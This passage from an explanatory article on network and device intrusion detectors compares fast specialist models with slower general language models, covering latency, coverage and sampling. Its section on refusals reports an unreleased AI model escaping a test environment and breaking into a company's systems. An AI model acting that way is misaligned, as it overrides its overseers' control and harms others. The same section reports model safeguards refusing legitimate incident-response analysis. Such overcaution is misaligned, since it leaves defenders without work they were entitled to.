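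Despite that average, FENIX did poorly on some malware families, correctly identifying only 34% of packets from Geodo and 47% from Neris. It may have labeled some of the other packets as a different kind of malware, which would still raise an alarm. In a simulation of much heavier traffic, with more flows than the switch could track, its overall score fell by 13.2%.

### Giving the model more to read

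Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Pegasus*, attacked the problem of table size itself. They note that a table with 21 input bits already exceeds the capacity of the newer Tofino 2. Their solution is to split the input into pieces, look up each piece separately and add the results. This works because the main operation in a neural network, multiplying an input *x* by a table of parameters *W*, is itself a sum:

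$$Wx = W_1x_1 + W_2x_2 + \dots + W_kx_k$$

A single table for two 8-bit inputs needs 2¹⁶, or 65,536, rows. Two separate tables need 256 each, or 512 altogether.

Pegasus saves more space by grouping similar inputs and storing one answer per group. In an example from the paper, the switch applies the function 0.4*x* + 1 to each number in the pair (3, 7). Two threshold checks place the pair in a group whose center is (2, 7.5), so the switch returns the stored answer for the center, (1.8, 4), instead of the exact answer, (2.2, 3.8). Further training adjusts the groups to reduce such errors. Across the models Zhang and colleagues tried, this approximation reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on average. The switch processed over 600 times as much traffic as four graphics processors, although Zhang and colleagues call that comparison idealized.

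The savings allowed the largest Pegasus model to use 3,840 bits of input, made up of 60 bytes from each of eight packets. The on-switch network from Brain-on-Switch used 18 bits at a time. The results on VPN traffic suggest that the extra input mattered more than the size of the model:

| Model | Input (bits) | Model size (kilobits) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain-on-Switch, without its transformer | 18 | 25.6 | 0.691 |
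| Pegasus, small | 128 | 11.4 | 0.752 |
| Pegasus, medium | 128 | 974 | 0.778 |
| Pegasus, large | 3,840 | 6,083 | 0.987 |

Making the model 85 times larger raised the score by less than 0.03 when the input stayed the same, while a sixfold increase in size together with the extra input raised it by 0.21. There is reason for some caution about the last score, because VPN traffic is encrypted and the model presumably couldn't read its content. The additional bytes may have included header details such as port numbers. Yan and colleagues avoided such details because a model can use them to memorize how particular machines are set up, which wouldn't help on another network.

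Pegasus can also run an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal traffic. Traffic that it reconstructs badly is unusual and might be an attack. Trained without any attacks, it ranked malicious traffic above normal traffic between 89% and 99% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is evidence that a switch could notice attacks that nobody has labeled, but it doesn't give the false-positive rate at the threshold where the switch would start blocking traffic.

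A detector can also run on a network card, at the entrance to a single server. In *FSNIC*, O'Cuill, Li and colleagues (2026) designed one for a card with an FPGA. Each artificial neuron takes only seven inputs of one or two bits each, so it becomes a lookup table with at most 2¹⁴, or 16,384, entries. The detector takes 6 nanoseconds per inference.

FSNIC gives the cleanest measurement of how much context improves accuracy, because the two inputs it compares are almost the same length. O'Cuill and colleagues compared 76 bits from a single packet's header with a 77-bit summary of eight consecutive packets, including their lengths, their directions and how many opened or closed a connection. On UNSW-NB15, a standard dataset, accuracy was 86.92% with the single packet and 97.68% with the summary.

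On the first dataset, the detector missed 1.49% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless traffic, or about 30,000 false alarms per million harmless windows. On a second dataset, CICIDS2017, it missed 7.14% of attacks but wrongly flagged only 0.06% of harmless traffic. The 6-nanosecond figure comes from a simulation of the detector alone. O'Cuill and colleagues had not yet run it on a card with live traffic. The figure also excludes the wait for eight packets to arrive. If they arrive a millisecond apart, that wait is 7 milliseconds, over a million times longer than the inference.

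### Speed against context

| System | What the fast model uses | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-packet tree | One packet's header | Line rate |
| Brain-on-Switch | Length and timing of eight packets | Line rate, or up to two seconds after referral |
| FENIX | Length and timing of up to nine packets | A few microseconds |
| Pegasus, large | 60 bytes from each of eight packets | Line rate |
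| FSNIC | A summary of eight packets | 6 nanoseconds, in simulation |

All five use very little context by the standards of a language model. More computing power wouldn't fully solve this, because the switch also needs memory for every open flow:

memory needed = number of flows × bits stored per flow

Zhang and colleagues' version of Brain-on-Switch stores 72 bits per flow, so a million flows need 72 megabits, over a third of the 200 megabits of SRAM in a Tofino 2 pipeline. The most compact version of the large Pegasus model needs 28 bits per flow, or 28 megabits for a million. A 50-kilobyte web page takes up 400,000 bits, so the pipeline's entire SRAM would hold 500 such pages.

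A switch can examine a packet's content, but the process is laborious. Singh and colleagues describe a firewall that copies each packet and sends the copy through the pipeline repeatedly, checking and removing one byte on each pass. A packet with 1,000 bytes of content could need 1,000 passes. Encryption also hides most of what the firewall might look for.

Line-rate detectors therefore suit attacks that show up in the size, timing and direction of packets, such as floods and network scans. They are poorly suited to judging whether a message is a lie. The switch designs are also harder to use in practice because Intel has discontinued the Tofino line. Gao and colleagues expect FENIX to work with other programmable chips, and they point to Broadcom's Trident 5, which has built-in neural traffic analysis. Outside developers have only limited ways to program that feature.

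### Reading the page in the browser

A phone or laptop has far more time per event than a switch, and it can inspect web pages after decryption. Google's Chrome has checked pages on the device for tech support scams since version 137, released in May 2025. In these scams, a page shows a fake virus warning and often fills the screen and disables the keyboard. The scammers then try to sell a useless repair or gain remote access.

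*Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how Chrome uses Gemini Nano, a small language model on the user's device, to help detect these scams. Chrome first watches for typical scam behavior, such as a page using the browser function that captures the keyboard. Gemini Nano then reads the suspicious page and extracts signals such as its apparent purpose. Chrome sends those signals to Safe Browsing, Google's online service for identifying dangerous sites, which combines them with other information about the site to decide whether the page is probably a scam. If it is, Chrome covers the page with a warning.

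Google runs part of the process on the device, even though its servers have much larger models, partly because the average malicious site exists for less than 10 minutes. Traditional protection depends on crawlers, programs that visit pages and add the bad ones to a blocklist, and such a short-lived site can easily appear and disappear between two visits. If a crawler reached each new page at a random moment in the hour after it appeared, it would catch a page that lasted 10 minutes only one time in six. Bawa and colleagues don't explain how Google measured the average, and a few long-lived sites could do more harm than many brief ones.

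The other reason to run the model in the browser is that it reads the page the visitor sees. A scammer can recognize a security crawler and show it a harmless page while real visitors get the fake virus warning.

Running a language model on every page would slow down the device, so Chrome uses Gemini Nano sparingly and limits its use of the graphics processor. Chrome also runs the model in the background, which keeps the browser responsive, but a visitor may see the scam before the warning. Chrome does not run the model on scams that avoid the triggering behavior, and it sends the model's signals only for users who have turned on Enhanced Protection. Other users benefit later, when Google adds newly discovered sites to its blocklists.

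Gemini Nano is a general-purpose model, so this system is better evidence for small, local models than for specialist ones. The announcement gives no recall, false-positive rate or response time. In May 2025, Google planned to bring the feature to Android that year and extend it to package-tracking and unpaid-toll scams.

### Listening for scams during a call

With phone calls, privacy is a stronger reason to keep the model on the device. Android's Scam Detection listens for speech patterns common in fraud and warns the user during the call. The phone neither stores the conversation nor sends it elsewhere, according to Google's *Staying One Step Ahead*. In one case Google describes, a California IT worker received a call that seemed to come from his bank. The caller knew his name and address and told a plausible story about a suspicious charge. The warning prompted him to hang up and check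 his banking app, which showed no such charge.

The feature is available on Google's Pixel phones in 12 countries and on Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the United States. It is off by default, runs only on calls the phone has identified as possible scams, and never runs on calls with contacts. A similar feature for text messages covers more than 20 countries. On some of the newest phones in the United States, Canada and Britain, the text-message version uses an on-device Gemini model to look for scams that develop gradually, such as false job offers and fake romances that end in a fraudulent investment.

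Google reports that Android's defenses protect users from over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. That total includes everything Android blocks or flags as possible spam, so it doesn't show how much the on-device models contribute. Checking each extra call costs Google almost nothing, but the detector works only on recent phones in supported countries, and only if the owner has turned it on.

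### Explaining alerts on a Raspberry Pi

Small organizations might want the same privacy for their network records. The Stratosphere Laboratory at the Czech Technical University in Prague has been testing whether a Raspberry Pi 5, an inexpensive computer about the size of a bank card, can run a language model that explains security alerts without sending them to a cloud service. The lab's own intrusion detection system, Slips, produces the alerts, and the language model turns a long list of them into a short summary for the person who has to respond.

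In November 2026, Stratosphere Laboratory reported in *Summarizing Security Alerts on a Raspberry Pi, Part 1* (2026) that the choice of runtime, the software that runs the model, affected performance more than the choice of model. Long prompts also slowed some models much more than others. The lab's *Research and analysis of performance of LLM on the Raspberry Pi 5* compares models mostly using a runtime called Ollama, which was easy to set up, although the lab intended to deploy a different one. The fastest model under Ollama may therefore not be the fastest in the final system.

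Only models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters are practical on this hardware, and the prompt and answer together should stay within about 2,000 tokens, according to Stratosphere Laboratory's *Network Event Summarization Dataset for Slips IDS*. The lab aims to summarize each incident in 10 to 15 seconds. At that speed, one device could summarize 5,760 to 8,640 incidents a day, which is probably plenty for a small office but far too slow for judging individual packets.

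Stratosphere Laboratory trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to summarize incidents, using about 480 examples and the best summaries that larger models had produced. A test in April 2026 compared it with general models on 47 incidents, with gpt-oss-120b as the judge. The specialist averaged 4.70 out of 10, according to *Summarization Fine-Tuned Model* (2026). It ranked above an untuned model twice its size but well below GPT-4o-mini, an older, inexpensive OpenAI model, which averaged 6.89. The specialist did best on incidents with fewer than 500 events. It couldn't fit enough of the record for longer incidents into its input, so its summaries were weakest for the incidents that an analyst would find hardest to read unaided.

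## How much time a defender has to decide

A model that takes 15 seconds to summarize an incident is useless in a network switch but quick enough for an analyst who will spend ten minutes on the case. Whether a detector is fast enough depends on what else has to happen before the harm is done:

response time = time to observe + time to decide + time to act

Observing means collecting enough evidence to judge, such as the first eight packets of a connection. The time to decide is the detector's latency. Acting is whatever stops the attack, from dropping a packet to repairing a server. The deadline is the moment after which a correct judgment can no longer prevent the harm. A faster detector changes the outcome only if

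$$t_{\text{observe}} + t_{\text{fast}} + t_{\text{act}} \;\le\; \text{deadline} \;<\; t_{\text{observe}} + t_{\text{slow}} + t_{\text{act}}$$

A faster detector doesn't help if observing and acting alone take longer than the deadline, or if the slower detector already meets it. Deadlines vary from attack to attack, so the value of a faster detector is the share of attacks whose deadline falls between the total time to observe, decide and act with the faster detector and the total with the slower one.

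In the function-judging test described earlier, the specialist took 2.3 seconds and Claude Sonnet took about thirty times as long, or 69 seconds. The examples below use these times, which are only illustrative for tasks other than reading code.

### Blocking a packet

To stop an attack that fits in one packet, a firewall has to decide before it forwards that packet. It could hold the traffic while a slower model runs, but this takes memory:

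memory needed = link speed × time to decide

On a 100-gigabit link, a defender whose model takes 2.3 seconds to decide must store about 29 gigabytes of traffic while waiting. If the model takes 69 seconds, the defender must store about 860 gigabytes. The 200 megabits of SRAM in a Tofino 2 pipeline would fill up in 2 milliseconds, so neither model is usable here, although one is thirty times faster than the other. Only detectors that run at line rate are fast enough.

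The deadline is looser when the harm builds up over many packets. Suppose an intruder copies a database at a steady rate over 100 seconds, taking another 1% of the data each second. If a firewall lets the transfer start and cuts it off after 2.3 seconds, the intruder gets about 2% of the data, compared with 69% if the firewall takes 69 seconds.

### Containing an intruder

Breakout time is how long an attacker takes to move from the first system they access to other machines on the same network (IBTimes UK, *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?*). CrowdStrike (2026), whose software monitors its customers' computers, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion the attackers began copying data out within four minutes of getting in.

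Suppose a suspicious event takes 30 seconds to reach the detector, and cutting the affected machine off from the network takes 10 seconds. The table shows the total response time if the system does this automatically, and if it first waits half an hour for an analyst's approval.

| | Specialist | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic isolation | 42 seconds | 1 minute 49 seconds |
| Isolation after an analyst approves | 30 minutes 42 seconds | 31 minutes 49 seconds |

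Both automatic systems would stop an average intruder, and neither would stop the 27-second one. To estimate what happens in between, assume that breakout times follow an exponential distribution with CrowdStrike's average. The share of intruders who have spread within *t* minutes is then

$$1 - e^{-t/29}$$

With automatic isolation, 2.4% of intruders would spread before the specialist's response and 6.1% before the general model's. With the analyst, the figures are 65% and 67%. The choice of model therefore changes the share by at most four percentage points, while removing the half-hour wait changes it by about sixty. The exponential curve is a guess, and if many attackers use scripts that spread within a minute or two, the faster model makes a larger difference than these figures show.

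Acting before a slower review is easiest when the action is reversible. If a company can reconnect a wrongly isolated laptop in a few minutes, it can isolate the laptop on the specialist's verdict and have a general model or an analyst review the case afterwards. A slow review then gives the attacker no extra time and only extends how long an innocent employee is offline. But the defender may have to wait for the slower check before cutting off a hospital's records server.

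Some attackers don't need to break out to steal data. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes a group that phones employees, takes over their accounts and copies files from the company's online services. In one case the group went from account takeover to data theft in under five minutes without moving to a second machine, so a response plan built around the 29-minute average breakout time would have been far too slow.

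### Attacks run by AI agents

AI agents are shortening some of these times, though the evidence so far is a small number of incidents that companies and governments chose to publish. *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an intrusion at an internet provider that Microsoft linked to an AI tool called CyberStrikeAI. The attacker planted web shells, small scripts for controlling a server remotely, on three machines within 13 minutes. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) covers an attack investigated by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, in which AI agents helped an attacker breach a company's network in under 10 hours, work that would normally take weeks. Switzerland has confirmed its first five attacks using AI agents, of which four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure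 (The Hacker News, *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators*, 2026).

These attacks also seem to be easier to notice. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google thinks such tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave noisy traces. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that agents used standard hacking tools and left distinct traces. An agent that makes hundreds of clumsy attempts in ten minutes leaves the defender less time to act, but it also produces evidence sooner. This could favor a defender who has automatic isolation in place.

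It isn't clear how much of the general speed-up comes from AI. CrowdStrike's figures imply that the average breakout time was about 48 minutes in 2024, and the company links the fall to attackers' use of AI. Kutscher (2026), of the Google-owned breach investigator Mandiant, is more cautious, writing in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. Most successful intrusions still came from ordinary human and technical failures. The agent attacks above are from the second half of 2026, so both views could be right for their own period.

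### Installing a patch

Patching takes much longer. In Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, exploited software flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The study looked at how over 13,000 organizations handled flaws on an official US list of those that attackers are known to have used. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43, as CyberScoop reported.

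Saving 67 seconds on a decision shortens a 43-day process by 0.002%. Whether 43 days is soon enough depends on when attackers arrive, and the three main measurements of that, from Mandiant, CrowdStrike and the security company VulnCheck, seem to contradict each other. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) analyzes 495 flaws whose exploitation became known in the first half of 2026.

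| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Mean time to exploitation, relative to the patch | 7 days before the patch |
| CrowdStrike | Exploitation of flaws with public attack code, timed from the code's release | 88% within 48 hours |
| Garrity | Median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation | 80 days, down from 120 in 2025 |

Mandiant reports a mean, which a few flaws exploited long before their patches can pull below zero. Its data also comes from victims that hired it after serious breaches. CrowdStrike leaves out flaws without public attack code and seems to count attacks, so a few frequently attacked flaws may dominate its figure. VulnCheck counts each flaw once, and a third of its cases are in website-management software such as WordPress plugins. About 23% of VulnCheck's flaws were exploited on or before publication, down from 29% in 2025. The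 number exploited within 31 days, roughly 200, has hardly changed since 2024.

A defender with the median patching time would finish five weeks before the 80-day figure and nearly six weeks after the 48-hour one. The model's latency changes neither result. Choosing the right flaws to fix first, which depends on accuracy, would help, and so would installing the fixes faster.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) presents the data that the security company Qualys contributed to the Verizon study, more than a billion repair records over four years. Each record concerns one instance of a flaw, and there were 527 million instances in the latest year, nearly eight times as many as four years earlier. Four weeks after a flaw joined the official list, 35% of instances were still open, compared with 27% the year before. The median time from detecting an instance to closing it stayed at 9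 days. Verizon's figure for a full fix is much longer, 43 days, probably because a full fix has to wait for the last neglected machine.

Verizon suggested that these records may show a maximum speed, or "speed of light," for any process that depends on human review, approvals and scheduled maintenance. Qualys sells software that automates repairs, so it stands to gain from that conclusion, but its data do show companies fixing more flaws than ever and still falling behind.

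In June, the US federal cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), issued a directive that ranks flaws by four criteria, including whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet and whether attackers can automate the exploit. According to CyberScoop, federal agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, and they must also check whether someone has already broken in. That check is sensible because many attackers will have struck before the third day.

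A fast detector can still help during the wait for a patch. On April 29, 2026, a researcher published attack code for CopyFail, a Linux flaw that gives an ordinary user full control of a machine. Ubuntu and other major versions of Linux had no patch yet. Just over 20 hours later, CrowdStrike found a group linked to Belarus using the flaw at a Ukrainian government body. CrowdStrike says its software stopped the group's remote-control program as soon as it ran. The defender could not have patched the flaw in time, but the attackers still had to do something recognizable after they got in, which gave a fast detector a chance to stop them.

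### Slow attacks

An attacker can also make the defender observe for as long as possible. *immUNITY*, a system by Wei, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), looks for attacks that send very little traffic, such as port scans, which try many addresses to find services that respond. In 15 minutes of traffic recorded on a Japanese internet backbone in December 2024, scans made up 71% of connections but only 17% of packets. A scan usually sends one or two packets per connection, too few for the neural network in Brain-on-Switch to classify.

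Wei and colleagues pair a Tofino switch with a network card that has its own processors and 32 gigabytes of memory. The switch forwards connections already judged harmless and diverts traffic from known attackers. It sends shortened records of everything else to the card, where a small decision-tree model identifies harmless connections from their third packet onward. Rules then count failed connections from each source. The suggested threshold for classifying a source as a scanner is 25 failures in 15 minutes.

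Once the card has identified a scanner, updating the switch takes 76 microseconds on average. The gap between packets from a scanning source was longer than that 98.3% of the time, so the switch is usually ready before the next packet arrives. But a scanner that makes one failed attempt a second takes 24 seconds to reach the threshold of 25 failures, over 300,000 times as long as the update. One that waits 40 seconds between attempts would need 16 minutes, which is longer than the counting period, so it never reaches the threshold. To catch it, the defender would have to count failures over a longer period rather than speed up the switch. Counting for longer takes more memory and risks flagging more harmless sources.

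On the Japanese recording, immUNITY found 99% of scanning sources, compared with 59% for NetBeacon, an earlier detector that runs entirely on a switch. The comparison somewhat favors immUNITY because Wei and colleagues labeled the scans with Zeek, an established detection program, and also adapted immUNITY's rules from Zeek. The score therefore partly measures agreement between two versions of the same rules.

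The switch diverts suspected attackers to a system that inspects their traffic more closely, instead of blocking them. Many users can share one internet address, and the busiest source in the recording made 35,697 harmless connections and only 58 that looked like scans. Because diversion is milder than blocking, some false alarms are tolerable.

Intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs under false identities. Intrusions involving a hidden remote-access program called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). These figures only cover cases serious enough for someone to call in investigators. Short times also don't always reflect good detection, because in 44% of ransomware cases the victim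 first learned of the intrusion from the attackers.

A model that took an hour to check each suspicious record would have had plenty of time to catch a 122-day intrusion. The difficulty was seeing the attackers' activity, because they hid BRICKSTORM on network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. Many companies also delete their logs after 90 days, so by day 393 their records of the break-in were long gone. A large general model that can read months of records together may be more useful here than a fast specialist, if the company has kept them.

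### Attacks prepared in advance and checks before release

Criminal groups often divide the work, with one breaking in and another stealing data or demanding a ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the first group's entry and the hand-off to the second fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that this pattern appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations. The hand-off is quick because the first group now installs the second group's software during the original infection. The second group can start work whenever it likes, perhaps weeks later, so a defender who doesn't respond within 22 seconds may still have plenty of time to remove the software before it is used.

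An attacker can also make speed irrelevant by preparing in advance. They can spend months finding a flaw and testing an exploit on private copies of the target's software, where no detector can interfere. Defenders can likewise search their code for flaws before releasing it, and a scan that runs overnight is fast enough if the release is next week.

The same reasoning applies to companies that make custom DNA for laboratories. Someone could try to order parts of a dangerous virus or a toxin gene, so many suppliers compare each order with known sequences of concern and have an expert review the matches. The DNA can't cause harm until it leaves the building. If making and shipping an order takes three days, a one-second check and a one-hour check both finish in time, and the supplier should use whichever misses fewer dangerous orders. Speed affects only the supplier's costs and how long honest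 customers wait.

With a benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA in the customer's own laboratory, the defender must decide before the run starts, and the customer may expect to begin within minutes. A small model on the machine could also work without an internet connection, though the machine's owner might then be able to tamper with the model.

### Faster chips for general models

Faster hardware is reducing the specialist's advantage in latency. The main limit on how fast a language model writes is how quickly the chip can read the model's parameters from memory, so companies such as Cerebras and Groq build chips that keep them in fast memory next to the processing units. Roughly,

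time to decide ≈ network delay + time to read the input + (tokens written ÷ tokens per second)

Claude Sonnet took 69 seconds for about 4,000 tokens, or 58 tokens a second if it wrote nearly all of them itself. In August 2025, Cerebras advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, the open model that Cloudflare uses to recheck suspicious scripts. At that speed, writing 4,000 tokens would take 1.3 seconds, and the general model's automatic response in the intruder example would take about 41 seconds, slightly less than the specialist's 42.

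This comparison is generous to the general model. gpt-oss-120b uses only about 5 billion of its parameters for each token, so a larger model would probably run more slowly on the same chips. Faster hardware would also help the specialist, which could then write its 218 tokens in under a tenth of a second. But once both models answer within a couple of seconds, the remaining difference rarely decides whether a defender contains an intruder in time.

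Better chips won't make general models fast enough to check each packet before letting it through. A model that generates 3,000 tokens a second takes a third of a millisecond to give a one-token answer, and in that time 50,000 of the smallest packets can arrive on a 100-gigabit link. Distance adds more delay. Light travels about 200 kilometers through optical fiber in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data center 1,000 kilometers away takes at least 10 milliseconds.

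### When the model refuses or goes offline

A fast model doesn't save a defender time if it refuses the request. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. Its security team asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyze the attack logs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained live attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team switched to GLM 5.2, an open Chinese model, which it ran on its own hardware, and reconstructed a timeline of about 17,600 events.

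Bianco (2026) argues in *The safety penalty* that most organizations could not have made that switch during an incident, and recommends that security teams measure how often their models refuse and keep a fallback ready. If a model answers in 4 seconds but refuses 2% of requests, and an analyst needs an hour to do each refused request by hand, the average time per request rises from 4 seconds to 76. This average understates the problem, because refusals are concentrated in the requests that contain real attack code, which are often the most urgent.

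The Hugging Face case is better evidence for running a model locally than for running a small one. GLM 5.2 is a large general model, and the refusals delayed the investigation but did not prevent detection. Still, a small model is much easier to run locally, and a specialist that outputs only a label cannot output a refusal.

Outages are a simpler version of the same problem. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an intruder can make it unreachable at a chosen time by cutting the company's internet connection. A detector on each machine keeps working in both cases, but if every machine runs the same software, one fault can affect them all. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

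## Coverage against an attacker's probes

Cheap, fast detectors keep attackers out only if the detectors cover the points that matter, and if attackers have to pass those points and lose something when caught. These are two of the premises set out at the start, and a short calculation shows how much the defense depends on each.

### Getting in before a detector notices

Suppose an attacker makes one probe after another, and each has a chance *s* of working if nobody stops it. A detector catches each probe with chance

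$$d = \text{coverage} \times \text{recall}$$

and the first catch ends the attempt for good. Each probe then has three possible results. The detector catches it (chance *d*), it gets in unnoticed (chance *s*(1−*d*)), or it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. If *P* is the chance of getting in eventually, then

$$P = s(1-d) + (1-s)(1-d)P$$

and solving for *P* gives

$$P = \frac{s(1-d)}{d + s(1-d)}$$

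In the table below, 1% of probes would succeed if nothing stopped them. The defender has the resources to run either a strong detector at a few points or a weak one at all of them.

| | Coverage | Recall | Chance of catching each probe | Chance the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong detector on a few points | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 17.5% |
| Weak detector on every point | 100% | 40% | 40% | 1.5% |

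An attacker is about twelve times less likely to get in when the weak detector is used everywhere than when the strong detector covers only a few points, even though the weak detector misses more than half of what it examines. An attacker with a 1% success rate per probe needs 100 probes on average to get in. With the strong detector on a few points, 63% of attackers would complete their first ten probes undetected, compared with 0.6% with the weak detector everywhere.

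Fort's argument for a thousand adequate detectives rests on this arithmetic, which depends on prices. Here the strong detector costs 20 times as much per point but catches only 2.25 times as many of the probes it examines. If it became cheap enough to cover 44% of points, the two options would be equally good, and with any more coverage the strong detector would be better. Falling prices for general models therefore weaken the case for covering every point with a weaker detector.

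### Attackers who can come back

The calculation assumes that an attacker gets only one chance. Someone who can return under a new identity, such as a different internet address or a newly created account, has a much better one:

$$P_n = 1 - (1-P)^n$$

Using 50 identities raises the attacker's chance of getting past the weak detector from 1.5% to about 52%. The attacker is almost certain to succeed against the strong detector if it covers only a few points.

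The attacker loses an average of *d* / (*s*(1−*d*)) identities for each break-in, or about 67 with the weak detector everywhere and 5 with the strong one on a few points. Losing 67 identities means losing only a few dollars if each is an internet address that costs a few cents, but more than a year's work if each is a stolen employee account that took a week to obtain. Detection has to set the attacker back, and the defender can influence by how much, for example by making new accounts harder to open.

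A recent campaign shows the scale at which attackers can retry. Over a few weeks in autumn 2026, a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, according to Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026). The agents had tried over 1,200 sites, many of them online shops, according to Colliander's *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (2026), so they succeeded at about one in twelve.

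Suppose each of those sites had also had a detector with a 40% chance of catching the attack. If each site defended only itself, the hacker's success rate would have fallen from about 8% to 5%, and the hacker would still have broken into about 60 sites. If the first site to catch the hacker could have warned all the others, and they could then have kept the hacker out, the chance of even one break-in would have been only 11%. A security vendor with thousands of customers can share warnings this way, but it also has to recognize the same attacker at a new address.

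### Attacks the detector never sees

The formula also treats every probe as a fresh roll of the dice. In practice a detector may have a blind spot, a class of attacks that it reliably misses. If one attacker in ten has an attack of that kind, and can keep probing until it works, the average chance of getting in is

$$0.1 \times 100\% + 0.9 \times 1.5\% \approx 11\%$$

Raising recall from 40% to 90% on the other attacks would only reduce this to about 10%. Almost all the remaining risk comes from attackers the detector can't detect, so adding a second detector that works differently would help the defender more.

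Recall alone doesn't show how large this problem is. A detector with 40% recall might catch four in ten of each attacker's probes, in which case 1.5% of attackers get in. Or it might always catch four kinds of attack out of ten and never the other six. If those kinds are equally common, 60% of attackers get in. Both detectors would get the same score on an ordinary test, which counts attacks one at a time. A more useful test would let each simulated attacker keep trying and count how many get in before the detector catches them.

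### Rehearsed attacks

An attacker who rehearses on a private copy of the target's software can make most of their failed attempts unseen. Hughes (2026), in *Cybersecurity’s Economics Are Broken. Automation Alone Won’t Fix It*, puts the cost of building a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, at roughly $2,000. This figure is a rough guide, since it comes from an opinion article by an executive in IBM's security services business.

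If rehearsal raises *s* from 1% to 80%, a single live attempt succeeds unnoticed with chance

$$s(1-d) = 0.8 \times 0.6 = 48\%$$

The weak detector worked well earlier because the attacker had to make about a hundred attempts, but a rehearsed attacker may make only one. To limit that attacker's chance of success to 5%, the defender would need to catch about 94% of attempts. With the strong detector on only 5% of points, this attacker would get in 76% of the time, so coverage still helps, but it is no longer enough without high recall.

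Breaking in is seldom the whole attack, however. In later tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a newer version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, and a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten. These success rates are far above 1%, but the corporate attack had 32 steps. If a detector had an independent 5% chance of catching each step, only 19% of attempts would complete all 32 undetected, and the overall success rate would fall from 60% to about 12%.

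That estimate is weak because it assumes that detections are independent. An intruder who uses a stolen password and the company's own administration tools may look harmless at every step, so a detector that misses the first step will probably miss the rest. Weak detectors along the path of an attack are most useful when the steps look different and the detectors examine different things.

### Known gaps

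Suppose a defender has a detector with 90% recall on 95% of all points and leaves the other 5% unwatched. An attacker who probes at random gets in about 0.2% of the time. An attacker who knows which points are unwatched can avoid detection by probing only there, and has a 63% chance of getting in within 100 probes. Average coverage is the same in both cases, so it is a poor measure of safety against an informed attacker.

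Attackers can often find out which machines have no detector. For example, anyone familiar with the network equipment where the BRICKSTORM malware hid would know that it can't run ordinary security software. A defender with too few detectors can move them around unpredictably, so that what an attacker has learned about the gaps goes out of date. This doesn't help with machines that can't run a detector or that the company has forgotten it owns.

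### What sampling gives up

Gaps in coverage also appear when network traffic outgrows the equipment that inspects it. A detector that can process 20 gigabits a second on a link carrying 40 has to skip half the packets. Papastergiou, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *XNET*, measured the resulting loss and built a system that chooses what to skip.

XNET runs on an ordinary server and sorts traffic mainly by outside address. It keeps every packet exchanged with addresses that 15 or fewer of the network's users have recently contacted, because new malware usually communicates with addresses like these. It also keeps all lookups of website names. For shared cloud services, it keeps only the opening packets of each connection, which tend to carry the most information. For very popular sites, such as video and social media services, it keeps a random 1% of packets. On a university's 100-gigabit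 link, this reduced the traffic by 78% to 84%.

To test how discarding traffic affects detection, Papastergiou and colleagues mixed recordings of 20 malware infections with 15 minutes of normal university traffic. They ran the mixture through Suricata, a program that compares traffic with rules describing known attacks, and it raised 2,792 alerts. They then discarded 75% of the traffic in several ways and counted the alerts that remained.

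The last column below shows the result of applying the earlier formula to those results, using the share of alerts kept as coverage and assuming 40% recall and a 1% success rate per probe.

| Method | Alerts kept | Chance the attacker gets in |
|---|---|---|
| Examine everything | 100% | 1.5% |
| XNET | 99.6% | 1.5% |
| Keep one connection in several, chosen at random | 21% | 10% |
| Pick random packets, then keep the rest of each one's connection | 2.9% | 46% |
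| Keep random packets | 1.2% | 67% |

Keeping a random quarter of the packets preserved barely 1% of the alerts, because many of Suricata's rules need several packets from the same connection. If an alert depends on three specific packets and each has a 25% chance of being kept, all three are kept only 1.6% of the time. A defender who inspects a quarter of all packets could reasonably report 25% coverage, though coverage measured by alerts is close to 1%.

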